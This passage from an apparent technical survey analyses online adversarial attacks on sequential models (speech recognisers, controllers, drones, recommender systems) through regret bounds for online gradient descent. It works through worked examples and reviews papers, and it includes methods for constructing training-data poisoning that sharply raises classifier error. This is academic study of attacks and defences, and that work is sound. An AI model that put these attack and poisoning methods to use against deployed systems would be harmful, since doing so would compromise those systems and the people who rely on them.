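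The attacker's noise masks the speech, but this is less of a problem for OGD. The gradient at $\delta_t$ depends on the altered sound $x_t+\delta_t$, which is roughly what the attacker's microphone records, so the attacker can feed that recording to a private copy of the recogniser and compute the gradient for a chosen target transcript. Pushing the recogniser away from the correct transcript is harder, because the attacker has to know what the speaker said.

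### The regret bound and its proof

Regret measures the shortfall against the best fixed perturbation, chosen after the whole stream is known:

$$R_T=\max_{u\in\mathcal K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(u)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(\delta_t).$$

This is a higher standard than a universal perturbation prepared on other data, because $u$ is fitted to this stream in hindsight, but a lower one than the clairvoyant attack, which can use a different perturbation at every step.

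The bound requires three conditions. The allowed set must be convex and have a finite width $D$, the largest distance between any two of its points. No gradient may be longer than $G$. Each gain must also be concave, which means that its graph never rises above a tangent. With step size $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, OGD then guarantees

$$R_T\le DG\sqrt T.$$

The proof follows the distance between $\delta_t$ and any fixed perturbation $u$ in the allowed set. Returning to a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

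$$\|\delta_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|\delta_t+\eta g_t-u\|^2=\|\delta_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t^\top(u-\delta_t)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Concavity gives $q_t(u)-q_t(\delta_t)\le g_t^\top(u-\delta_t)$. Rearranging the first inequality to bound the right-hand side gives

$$q_t(u)-q_t(\delta_t)\le\frac{\|\delta_t-u\|^2-\|\delta_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

If OGD loses a lot to $u$ at one step, it must also move closer to $u$, and it can only do that for so long. Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

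$$R_T\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2},$$

which equals $DG\sqrt T$ for the chosen step size.

The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs are generated, so the bound holds even if someone designs the stream to make the attacker fail. If the victim is recurrent, $q_t$ also depends on earlier perturbations through the hidden state, which changes what the comparison with $u$ means.

An attacker who does not know $T$ can use the step size $D/(G\sqrt t)$ at step $t$, which raises the bound to $1.5\,DG\sqrt T$. Delayed gradients also raise the bound. If each gradient arrives $d$ steps late, the attacker can run $d+1$ separate copies of OGD in turn, so that each copy has its gradient before its next move. Their bounds add up to $DG\sqrt{(d+1)T}$, so a delay of 99 steps makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no delay.

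### What the bound is worth on four streams

Suppose the gain is $g_t\delta$, where $\delta$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and $|g_t|\le 1$. The width is then $D=0.2$ and the gradient limit is $G=1$. With $T=10{,}000$ steps, the bound is $0.2\times1\times100=20$ and the step size is 0.002. The table gives the results for four streams when OGD starts at zero. The figures for random signs are averages.

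| Value of $g_t$ | Best fixed perturbation | Clairvoyant attack | OGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 997 |
| +1 for the first half, then −1 | 0 | 1,000 | 987 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 0 | 1,000 | −10 |
| Random signs | 8 | 1,000 | 0 |

If $g_t$ is always +1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 980. OGD gains more than that because it moves from zero to 0.1 in only 50 steps and then stays there.

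If the signs alternate, any fixed perturbation gains as much as it loses, so the best one gains 0. The bound then guarantees only that OGD will not end below −20. OGD loses 10, because it moves to 0.002 after each positive step and is still there when the sign turns negative. Its regret of 10 is within the bound of 20, but an attacker who knew each sign in advance would have gained 1,000.

No other online method could offer a much better guarantee than OGD. If each sign is a fresh coin toss, no online attacker can gain anything on average. The best fixed perturbation still gains about 8 on average, because it is chosen in hindsight to suit whichever sign came up more often. Every online method therefore has a regret of at least about 8 on some stream, compared with OGD's upper limit of 20.

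The bound is also weak for short streams. If $g_t$ is always +1, it guarantees OGD no gain over four steps. Over 20 steps, the length of the driving clips that Joe and colleagues attacked, it guarantees a gain of only 1.1, while the best fixed perturbation gains 2.

### Comparing the attacker with a changing perturbation

When the sign changes once, halfway through, OGD gains 987 while the best fixed perturbation gains 0. Dynamic regret measures how well OGD adapted, which ordinary (static) regret does not, by comparing the attacker with a sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may change at every step. If each $u_t$ is the best perturbation for its step, the sequence is the clairvoyant attack.

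The bound now depends on how far the sequence moves in total, $P=\sum_t\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$. The earlier proof still works, except that each move of the benchmark can change the squared distance by up to $2D$ times the length of the move. With the same step size as before, the shortfall is at most

$$G\sqrt T\,(D+P).$$

A single switch from 0.1 to −0.1 gives $P=0.2$ and a bound of 40, so OGD must gain at least 960. Each further switch adds 20 to the bound, and after 49 switches the guaranteed gain is zero. An attacker who knows in advance to expect 49 switches can choose a larger step size, about 0.02, and guarantee a gain of about 800. If the sign alternates at every step, the bound is 200,000, which is useless because the best and worst possible results differ by only 2,000. Dynamic regret uses the standard an attacker would want, but OGD can only meet it if the best perturbation changes slowly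 or rarely.

The attacker can also learn a rule for setting each perturbation, instead of learning the perturbation itself. For example, it can set $\delta_t=m\,g_{t-1}$ and use OGD to adjust $m$ between −0.1 and 0.1. On the alternating stream, $g_tg_{t-1}$ is always −1, so the gain at each step is $-m$. The best fixed rule, $m=-0.1$, gains almost 1,000, and OGD is guaranteed to gain almost 980. The method and the proof are the same as before, but the fixed benchmark is now a rule that reacts to the stream. The attacker has to choose the type of rule before the stream begins, and the guarantee is useful only if some fixed rule of that type gains a lot on the stream.

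A regret guarantee can rely on forecasts instead of slow change. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) studies a controller that plans ahead using forecasts of disturbances, much as Joe and colleagues' attacker does with inputs. If the number of steps it can forecast grows in proportion to $\log T$, where $T$ is the length of the run, its dynamic regret against the best offline policy stays constant as $T$ grows, even when an adversary chooses the disturbances. This guarantee applies to the controller, and an attacker would need a separate proof.

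### When the gain is not concave

Neural networks rarely give concave gains, and without concavity the bound can fail. Suppose the gain is $\delta^2$ at every step, with $\delta$ again between −0.1 and 0.1. If OGD starts at zero, where the gradient is zero, it never moves and gains nothing. A fixed perturbation of 0.1 gains 100 over 10,000 steps, so OGD's regret is 100. With $G = 0.2$, the formula would have limited it to 4.

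The attacker's goal affects whether the bound applies. For a linear victim, the squared distance between its output and a target is a convex function of the perturbation. An attacker who wants to bring the output close to a target therefore has a concave gain, and the bound holds. An attacker who wants to push the output far from its correct value has a convex gain, as in the $\delta^2$ example, so the bound does not apply.

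Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, explain that no change to OGD could restore the original guarantee in general. If the same gain came at every step, a method with low regret would end up close to the global maximum, and finding that maximum for non-concave functions is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They propose local regret, which measures only whether the method stays near points where the gradient vanishes. Let $Q_t$ be the average of the latest $w$ gains. Local regret is

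$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_{\mathcal K}Q_t(\delta_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\mathcal K}$ is the projected gradient, the part of the gradient that the attacker can still follow without leaving the allowed set. Averaging over a window is necessary because the latest gain can point in a random new direction every time, and no method could then keep its gradient small.

Their algorithm keeps taking gradient steps on $Q_t$ after each round until its projected gradient is small enough. If no gain has a slope above 1, local regret can be as low as $9T/w^2$. For $T=10{,}000$ and $w=100$, this is 9, which corresponds to a typical slope of 0.03. Computation grows with $Tw^2$, so this example takes on the order of 10,000 gradients per live step, while OGD uses one. The attacker also has to store the last 100 inputs and rerun them through a copy of the victim with new perturbations, which an attacker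 who sees only scores cannot do.

Even then, low local regret does not imply a successful attack. In the $\delta^2$ example, an attacker who stays at zero has no local regret, although zero is the worst choice. On the alternating stream with $w=2$, successive gains cancel in the average, so local regret never exceeds 0.25, even if the attacker chooses the wrong sign every time and loses 1,000. The guarantee is most useful if the gains change slowly and their local maxima are about equally high. Mądry and colleagues found maxima of similar height for single images.

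The bounds also assume a limit on the size of the gradient, but in some recurrent networks the gradient can grow without limit as the stream gets longer. Vural, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *RNN-based Online Learning*, where they used local regret to train a recurrent network's weights on a live stream. They solved it by keeping the norm of each weight matrix at or below some $\lambda<1$. Restricting a victim's weights in the same way would make the victim contracting and so limit the attacker's gradient, but the attacker does not choose those weights.

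### Learning from scores alone

An attacker who sees only a score can estimate the gradient by adding a small random probe. The attacker keeps a base perturbation $w_t$, commits $w_t+rv_t$, where $v_t$ is a random direction of length 1 and $r$ is the size of the probe, and then computes

$$\hat g_t=\frac{p}{r}\,q_t(w_t+rv_t)\,v_t,$$

where $p$ is the number of entries in the perturbation. A high score moves the base towards the probe and a low score moves it less, or away if the score is negative. For a linear gain, the estimate is correct on average. For other gains, it is the gradient of a smoothed version of the gain, which differs more from the real one as $r$ grows.

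Any single estimate can be far off, because the formula divides by $r$. In the example with $g_t\delta$, estimates can be as large as $0.1/r$ although the true gradient is never above 1. A larger probe reduces this error, but the base then has to stay at least $r$ away from the limit of 0.1, which can cost up to $r$ per step. Putting both effects into the OGD bound gives

$$(0.2-2r)\cdot\frac{0.1}{r}\cdot\sqrt T+rT.$$

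For 10,000 steps, the best probe size is about 0.014, and the regret bound is about 263, compared with 20 for an attacker who sees gradients. If $g_t$ is always +1, the attacker is guaranteed an expected gain of at least 737 instead of 980. The bound grows with $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. It also increases with $p$, which is 16,000 for one second of audio.

*Model-free False Data Injection Attack in Networked Control Systems* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this estimate to steer a physical system whose equations the attacker doesn't know. At each step, the attacker injects a signal of limited energy into the system's state and scores the output by its distance from a chosen path. The estimate uses the difference between the current and previous scores instead of the current score alone, and the attacker then takes one projected gradient step.

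Subtracting the previous score helps if the gain changes slowly. With $g_t$ always +1 and a probe of 0.014, estimates stay below about 2 instead of reaching 7. If the sign of $g_t$ alternates, successive scores can differ by 0.2, so the estimates can reach 14.

Luo and colleagues compare their attack with the best signal for each step, a dynamic benchmark, and state that the average gap shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. Their proof doesn't establish this. It treats the attacker's objective as convex, which isn't among their listed assumptions and would be false for many nonlinear systems. The proof's final inequality also contains the term $194M^2p^2$, where $M$ limits the slope of the objective and $p$ is the number of entries in the signal. The theorem leaves out this term, which does not shrink with time. For $M=1$ and a signal with two entries, as in their simulations, it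 equals 776.

The attack did work in those simulations, on a small linear system. The gap settled at about 0.02 when the attacker wanted a constant output and stayed below 0.11 when the target rose by 0.0001 per step. These are easy conditions for a gradient method, because the best signal barely changes. The theory requires a random probe, but the simulations used one that rotated in a fixed pattern, so they do not test the theorem directly.

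### Building poisoned data with a regret bound

Regret bounds have also helped researchers to construct attacks on training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of harmful examples to a training set of $n$ clean ones. The defender removes examples that look like outliers and trains a classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and prepares the examples by playing out a game on a computer:

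1. Find the example that the current simulated model handles worst, among those that would pass the outlier test.
2. Add it to the poisoned set.
3. Update the simulated model with a gradient method similar to OGD, using the clean data and the new example.

After $\varepsilon n$ rounds, the attacker has the whole poisoned set. The regret in this game belongs to the simulated model, which tries to keep its loss low against whatever examples the attacker picks. If its regret is low, its average loss during the game is close to the loss of the best fixed model for the finished data. But every example was the worst possible for the model at that moment, so the average loss during the game is at least as high as the loss that the strongest poisoned set could force on a defender who trains on it. The finished set must therefore be nearly as harmful as the strongest one. The difference in training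 loss is at most

$$\frac{\text{regret after }\varepsilon n\text{ rounds}}{\varepsilon n},$$

and it shrinks as the dataset grows, provided that the loss is convex and the outlier test does not depend on the poisoned data.

On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the classifier's error rate from 12% to 23%. On two image datasets, the error rate stayed at or below 4% even with 30% poisoned data, as long as the outlier test used the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attack raised the error rate to 40% on one of these datasets, which consists of images of the digits 1 and 7.

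Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, use the same idea to make the victim learn a particular model that the attacker has chosen. In each round, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then adds the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. After $T$ rounds, the largest remaining excess is at most

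$$\frac{\text{regret after }T\text{ rounds}+C}{\gamma T},$$

where $C$ is the extra loss of the target model on the clean data compared with the normally trained model, and $\gamma$ is a constant for the task. If the training loss is strongly convex, regret grows only with $\log T$, so the victim's model approaches the target as the attacker adds examples. The attacker doesn't have to decide on the number of examples beforehand.

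Both attacks use online learning, but they are offline. The attacker has all the clean data from the start, the rounds are simulated, and nothing reaches the victim until the attacker releases the finished set, so the attacker could still discard an example from round 5 after seeing the result of round 500. Suya and colleagues describe their setting as offline. A bound on a simulated model's regret gives no guarantee to the online attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019), who does not know the clean data still to come.

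### Few attacks with a proven bound

Few attacks on sequential models seem to apply OGD across time and prove a regret bound for the attacker. Luo and colleagues' method is similar to OGD, but their proof has the gaps described above. Chen and Zhu know or estimate how their system behaves, so they compute attacks with optimal control. Margiotta and colleagues tune constant attacks by simulating the learner on past data, and they measure the attacks' performance by experiment.

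In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) claim a sublinear regret bound for an attack on recommendation systems, meaning that the attacker's average shortfall per attack tends to zero. The targeted systems use descriptions of several options, such as films, to choose one, and learn from the user's response. The attacker alters the descriptions and sees only which option the system picks, so it trains a substitute model to imitate the system. It runs PGD on the substitute to compute each perturbation before committing it. Over time, the attacker learns how to weigh three goals: making the target option look best, keeping the altered data close to normal, and avoiding sudden changes between perturbations.

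The claimed bound covers only the choice of these three weights, so it compares the attack with a much narrower benchmark than the best possible attack. The bound also depends on how well the substitute imitates the victim, because an imitation error that stayed the same size would add a similar loss to every attack. Telikani and Gandomi analyse this error for a victim whose behaviour changes by a limited amount and a substitute that is regularly retrained. In tests on three datasets, they report that their attack reduced the victim's reward by 2.8 times as much as earlier attacks did. They also cite a bound that grows with $T^{3/4}$ for an earlier score-based attack on graph neural networks, but that victim was a static model.

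The clearest bound for an attacker comes from control theory. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, look for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that make a controller perform as badly as possible. The attacker knows the equations of the physical system but not how the controller works. They prove a regret bound that grows with $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, under these conditions:

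- The system is linear and stable, or a known feedback rule can make it stable.
- The cost is quadratic, with bounded coefficients.
- The controller's actions are bounded.

The benchmark is the best fixed rule that computes each disturbance as a linear function of the controller's recent actions, like the rule $\delta_t=m\,g_{t-1}$ but with more inputs.

The attacker wants to maximise a quadratic cost, so its gain is convex and the OGD proof doesn't apply. Ghai and colleagues instead use the follow-the-perturbed-leader method. At each step, the attacker adds a small random term, which stops a clever opponent from predicting its choice, and then finds the rule that would have done the most damage so far. This requires finding a global maximum at every step, which is usually too hard for non-concave gains, but efficient algorithms can do it for a quadratic function within a ball. In the $\delta^2$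 example, this attacker would choose 0.1 or −0.1 instead of getting stuck at zero.

They also tested ordinary gradient steps, for which they had no guarantee, on 11 random linear systems over 200 time steps. The scores below put the most damaging method for each controller at 1:

| Attack | Standard controller (LQR) | Adaptive controller | Worst-case controller ($H_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the perturbed leader | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
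| Online gradient steps | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| $H_\infty$ disturbances | 0.980 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Random directions | 0.328 | 0.323 | 0.552 |

The $H_\infty$ disturbances come from a worst-case analysis of the system and do not adapt to the controller. Gradient steps did far better than random disturbances, so an attack can work well without a guarantee. Their results varied more between systems than the perturbed leader's did, and they were less effective against PX4, a widely used drone controller, in a realistic flight simulator.

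Regret bounds are easier to find for defenders. In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) prove one for a controller of a linear system with any convex cost. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), a defender uses OGD, with one projected step per round, to adjust how readily a classifier raises an alarm. These defenders have an easier problem because OGD can minimise a convex cost, whereas an attacker who tries to maximise the same cost lacks the concavity that the proof requires.

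## What does regret mean when earlier perturbations still affect the system?

The regret bound for OGD assumes that each gain depends only on the current perturbation. In a system with memory, earlier perturbations also affect the gain because they change the states that follow. Unlike ordinary regret, policy regret includes this effect because it is calculated by replaying the stream from the start with the alternative perturbation. An attacker can keep policy regret low if the influence of old perturbations fades. Ghai and colleagues proved a bound of nearly this kind for attacks on controllers of linear physical systems, but no comparable bound seems to exist for nonlinear recurrent networks or transformers.

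### An alternative that only looks better

Suppose an attacker controls the wind around a drone. The gust $w_t$ is between −1 and 1, the controller answers with a correction $u_t$, and the drone's next position is $x_{t+1}=u_t+w_t$. The controller expects each gust to continue, so it cancels the previous one by setting $u_t=-w_{t-1}$. The position is then

$$x_{t+1}=w_t-w_{t-1},$$

and the attacker gains $x_{t+1}^2$ at each step.

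A steady gust of +1 gains the attacker nothing after the first step, because the controller cancels it. Ordinary regret changes $w_t$ in hindsight but keeps $w_{t-1}$ fixed, so a gust of −1 appears to gain $(-1-1)^2=4$ at every step, and the attacker's ordinary regret is about 4 per step. But an attacker who had used −1 throughout would also have gained nothing after the first step, because the controller would have cancelled that gust too.

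Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret imagines an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's actual moves while the player secretly makes different ones. They define policy regret instead. For an attacker who maximises a gain, with $v$ for the fixed alternative, it is

$$\max_{v\in\mathcal K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(v,\dots,v)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_t).$$

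Ordinary regret would have $q_t(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{t-1},v)$ in the first sum. In the drone example, the steady gust of +1 has zero policy regret because no other fixed gust would have gained more.

Ordinary regret can also be low when an attack fails. Suppose a system permanently blocks the attacker if the first perturbation is positive, and the attacker starts with a positive one. No later perturbation gains anything, so ordinary regret is zero, although an attacker who started with a negative perturbation might have gained at every step. An online method that receives only its own scores cannot determine in advance which first perturbation to avoid, and Arora and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no such method can guarantee low policy regret if the system's memory is unlimited.

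If the memory is limited, such an attacker can hold each perturbation for a block of steps longer than the memory and treat the block's average score as a single result. Perturbations from earlier blocks then affect only the start of each block. But the attacker learns more slowly, and a regret bound that grew with $\sqrt T$ now grows with $T^{2/3}$.

### Online optimisation with memory

*Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2013) recovers the $\sqrt T$ rate for a player with more information. The gain at step $t$ depends on the current decision and the last $H$ ones, and after each step the player can work out what any other sequence of those decisions would have gained. A white-box attacker can do this by rerunning the last few inputs through a private copy of the victim.

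The attacker then considers the gain from using one perturbation throughout those steps,

$$\tilde q_t(\delta)=q_t(\delta,\dots,\delta),$$

and takes a gradient step on $\tilde q_t$ at $\delta_t$. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) sets out this version of OGD step by step. The bound requires $\tilde q_t$ to be concave.

The gradient belongs to an imagined stream in which the attacker had used $\delta_t$ for all $H+1$ steps. The real stream is close to it because OGD moves slowly. If the step size is $\eta$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the perturbation from $j$ steps ago is at most $j\eta G$ away from the current one. Let $L$ limit how strongly the gain responds to any single past perturbation. The real and imagined gains then differ by at most

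$$L\sum_{j=1}^{H}j\eta G=\tfrac12\,\eta LG\,H(H+1).$$

Adding this difference to the OGD bound for every step gives

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}+\frac{\eta LG\,H(H+1)\,T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the width of the allowed set. The best step size still makes the total proportional to $\sqrt T$, but with a larger constant. For example, let the gain be $g_t$ times the average of the last 25 perturbations, with $|g_t|\le1$ and perturbations between −0.1 and 0.1. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 100, compared with 20 when only the current perturbation counts.

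Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) prove in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the additional regret caused by memory. They divide the stream into blocks and draw a random sign for each. Within a block, the loss depends only on decisions made up to the block's first step. The player learns the sign only after making those decisions and cannot change them.

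### Keeping only the recent past

The effect of a perturbation on a physical system or recurrent model does not end after a fixed number of steps. In a linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\dots$, a perturbation from $k$ steps earlier reaches the current state multiplied by $A^k$. If the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, less than 0.01% of a perturbation remains after 93 steps, so the analysis can ignore older ones with little loss of accuracy. The history length $H$ it needs grows only with the logarithm of the run length $T$. In this example, a run a hundred times as long needs about 44 more steps of history.

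Kumar and colleagues avoid the cut-off by measuring memory directly, with the sum $\sum_k k\|A^k\|$. This sum is 2 if the state keeps half of its value at each step and 90 if it keeps 90%. Moving from half to 90% also makes the system more sensitive to a steady push, and the two effects together multiply their regret bound by 15. The effect of a steady push also builds up to five times the size it reaches in the first case, so the bound is about three times as large relative to what the attacker can achieve.

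If the system amplifies old differences, the sum is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A contracting recurrent network meets the fading condition, but unstable networks, in which a small perturbation can greatly change later states, do not.

### A rule instead of a fixed push

Policy regret is meaningful in the drone example, but the best fixed gust is a poor standard because the controller cancels any fixed gust. Gusts that alternate between +1 and −1 move the drone by 2 and gain the attacker 4 at each step. After starting with one gust in each direction, the attacker can produce this sequence with a fixed rule, $w_t=-u_{t-1}$, which pushes against the controller's previous correction.

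Ghai and colleagues use a benchmark class of such rules, which they call control-disturbance generators:

$$w_t=\sum_{i=1}^{H}M^{[i]}u_{t-i}+w_0.$$

The matrices $M^{[i]}$ determine how each disturbance responds to the controller's last $H$ actions, and a limit on their combined size keeps the class of rules bounded. If the matrices are all zero, the disturbance is the constant $w_0$. With a long enough history, these rules can approximate an attacker that is a linear dynamical system reacting to the state.

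A rule that sets each perturbation directly from the current state would be simpler but harder to optimise. For example, if $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+w_t$ and the rule is $w_t=mx_t$, the state after ten steps is $(0.5+m)^{10}x_0$, and its square is a polynomial of degree 20 in $m$. If the rule instead uses a sequence of recorded actions, the state is linear in the rule's matrices, so a quadratic cost is also quadratic in those matrices.

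A fixed input is sometimes a better benchmark than a rule. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) considers a controller whose costs are lowest at some state other than zero. A stabilising linear rule without a constant term drives the system to zero, while a suitable fixed input holds it near the cheapest state. The same would apply to an attacker who wants to hold a system at a chosen target. Hebbar and Langbort prove a $\sqrt T$ regret bound against the best fixed input. If the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, and their other constant is 1, that bound is about 30 times as large as it would be without dynamics. Including $w_0$ in Ghai and colleagues' rule allows for both fixed and rule-based attacks.

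### The controller's side of the problem

Ghai and colleagues took the form of their rule from a method for defenders. Agarwal and colleagues study a controller that faces arbitrary disturbances of limited size in a linear system,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

with any sequence of convex costs. The controller knows $A$ and $B$, so it can calculate each disturbance one step later from $w_{t-1}=x_t-Ax_{t-1}-Bu_{t-1}$. It then acts on both the state and the recent disturbances:

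$$u_t=-Kx_t+\sum_{i=1}^{H}M^{[i]}w_{t-i}.$$

The engineer chooses $K$ beforehand to keep the system stable, and the controller learns the matrices during the run. The drone controller is a small example, with $K=0$ and $M^{[1]}=-1$.

The state is linear in the matrices, so convex costs remain convex and OGD with memory can be applied. Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret against the best stable linear controller grows no faster than $\sqrt T\log T$. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) extends this approach to systems with unknown $A$ and $B$.

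### How the attacker learns the rule

Ghai and colleagues exchange the roles. Their attacker knows the physical system and sees the controller's actions, but the controller itself is a black box and may be adaptive, nonlinear or have a memory of its own. Their perturbed-leader algorithm, MOTR (Memory Online Trust Region), repeats these steps within a single run:

1. The attacker computes $w_t$ from the current rule and the controller's past actions, and commits it.
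2. The controller acts, and the system moves to its next state.
3. The attacker calculates the cost that any other rule would have caused at this step if it had been in use for the last $H$ steps. This calculation starts from a state of zero and uses the controller's recorded actions. The result is a quadratic function of the rule's matrices.
4. The attacker adds the coefficients of this function to a running total.
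5. The attacker adds a small random term to the total and finds the rule that maximises it. This becomes the next rule.

Because a sum of quadratics is another quadratic, the attacker stores only one set of coefficients however long the run lasts.

Gradient ascent could fail at the fifth step. For example, a rule might have a single number $z$ between −1 and 1 and a total gain of $z^2+0.5z$. The gradient at −0.5 is −0.5, so gradient ascent from there moves to −1 and stops with a gain of 0.5. The best choice is $z=1$, with a gain of 1.5.

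With one number, the attacker can check both ends. With many, the limit on the rule's size is a ball, whose surface has infinitely many points. Maximising a quadratic over a ball is called a trust-region problem:

$$\max_{\|z\|\le r}\ z^\top Pz+p^\top z.$$

Algorithms can solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even when the function has false maxima. One way to see this is through the conditions for a solution on the surface of the ball:

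$$(\lambda I-P)z=\tfrac12p,\qquad \|z\|=r,$$

where $\lambda$ is at least zero and at least as large as every eigenvalue of $P$. In most cases, the search over all directions reduces to a search for the single number $\lambda$. In the small example, $P=1$ and $p=0.5$. The true maximum at $z=1$ gives $\lambda=1.25$, which is allowed, while the false one at $z=-1$ gives $\lambda=0.75$, which is below $P$ and so excluded.

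The shape of the limit affects how hard the maximisation is. If each entry had its own limit, as under the $p=\infty$ norm, the allowed set would be a box, and maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general.

### What the theorem guarantees

For a stable or stabilisable linear system with bounded quadratic costs and bounded controls, MOTR's expected regret against the best rule in the class is at most

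$$\tilde O\big(\mathrm{poly}(\mathcal L)\sqrt T\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. $\mathcal L$ adds up the dimensions of the system, the limits on its matrices, costs and controls, the allowed size of the rule and a term for how slowly the past fades. The average shortfall per step tends to zero, but it may take a very long time. In the underlying bound for learning over a ball, regret grows with $d^{5/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the rule. For $d=H=10$, and with every other constant set to 1, the guaranteed average shortfall falls below 1 only after 100 million steps.

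The benchmark also keeps the controller's actions as recorded when it recalculates the states that another rule would have caused, although a real controller would have reacted differently. In the drone example, suppose the attacker uses a steady gust of +1, so that every recorded correction is −1. With these corrections held fixed, a steady gust of −1 appears to gain 4 per step, though the controller would have cancelled it. The rule $w_t=-u_{t-1}$ appears to gain nothing because it reproduces the gust of +1, but with the right start it would gain 4 per step against a controller that reacts.

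The theorem therefore bounds policy regret with respect to the physics, but ordinary regret with respect to the controller's reactions. Holding the controller's actions fixed also makes the third step of the algorithm quadratic, so the attacker could not correct the benchmark and keep the same method. An engineer who uses the algorithm to verify a controller may miss a weakness that a different disturbance would have triggered, even if the attacker's regret is low.

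Agarwal and colleagues make the corresponding choice for controllers, comparing them on the recorded disturbances. This is harmless when the disturbance is natural wind, which doesn't respond to the controller. If the disturbances come from an attacker like MOTR, the comparison has the same flaw.

### Linear systems and a simulated drone

Ghai and colleagues' experiments measure actual costs, so the flaw in the benchmark does not affect the results. Each random linear system had four state variables, two controls and two disturbance channels, and was run from ten starting points. MOTR scored at or near 1 against all three controllers, including the adaptive one, which uses Agarwal and colleagues' method.

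Two baselines that did not account for the controller were much weaker. One used sinusoidal disturbances, with frequency and phase optimised offline for the system without its controller. It scored 0.564 against the standard controller, 0.540 against the adaptive one and 0.767 against the worst-case ($H_\infty$) one. The other, Gaussian noise, scored 0.444, 0.438 and 0.744, although its average size was slightly above the limit for the other attacks.

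The gain from learning during the run was smaller than these differences suggest. In the experiments, MOTR started from the precomputed $H_\infty$ disturbance and learned what to add to it. Compared with the $H_\infty$ disturbance alone, learning raised the score by 0.020 against the standard controller and by 0.051 against the adaptive one. Both amounts are below the reported spread of the $H_\infty$ scores (0.035 and 0.107). Learning could not improve the score against the $H_\infty$ controller, because the precomputed disturbance is already the best response to it. The experiments also rescaled disturbances to a common size, which the theorem does not cover.

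The drone test used the AirSim simulator, with a hovering quadcopter that had 13 state variables and four motors. The attacker set the wind along three axes but could change it only once every 0.25 seconds, which kept the oscillations to those that occur in real wind. Because flight is nonlinear, Ghai and colleagues fitted a linear model to simulator data near hover, and the attacker learned using that model. The simulation ran in roughly real time on one desktop processor.

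Strong updrafts and downdrafts were clearly the best attack. In 14 runs against the simulator's own controller, the $H_\infty$ disturbance exploited them almost as well as MOTR did. In 15 runs against PX4, the controller adapted and weakened the $H_\infty$ attack, but MOTR adapted in turn and stayed effective. Learning during the run therefore helped more against PX4 than on the linear systems, although the theorem no longer applies in this setting.

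### Nonlinear recurrent networks and transformers

For a nonlinear recurrent network, the hidden state is not linear in the attacker's rule, so the total gain is no longer quadratic and the attacker cannot find the best rule by solving a trust-region problem. The influence of old perturbations also may not fade. Kumar and colleagues leave nonlinear histories, including those that fade, as an open problem because the losses become non-convex.

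A transformer that reads a limited window is easier to analyse because an input's direct influence ends once it leaves the window. If the window is 30 seconds long and the attacker emits noise in half-second pieces, $H$ is about 60. But a perturbation need not weaken while it remains in the window, and its effects can continue after it leaves the window if the recogniser bases new words on those already written. Even so, the gain is not quadratic.

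A white-box attacker has one advantage over MOTR. With a private copy of the network, the attacker can rerun recorded speech with a different rule and see how the network would have reacted, instead of holding its reactions fixed. Ghai and colleagues' bound for following the perturbed leader with memory holds for any gains with limited slopes, quadratic or not, as long as the attacker can find a nearly global maximum of their sum. For a network with limited memory, the main obstacle is therefore finding that maximum, which PGD can attempt but isn't guaranteed to do.

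Bhatia and Sridharan (2020), in *Online learning with dynamics*, prove that low policy regret is possible for some nonlinear systems and non-convex losses. Their conditions limit how rich the policy class is and how far the actual loss can differ from what it would have been if the latest policy had been used from the start. But they prove only that a suitable online method exists and don't give one that an attacker could run.

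Recent work only partly closes the gap. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) studies nonlinear dynamics, but the learner runs one policy per episode over many episodes, and the noise is random. This setting is closer to that of an attacker who gets many separate attempts against the same kind of victim than to that of one who must learn within a single stream. Hebbar and Langbort improve the benchmark but keep the dynamics linear. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) also belongs to the line of research that Agarwal and colleagues began with linear systems.

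## When should an attacker with few attempts use them?

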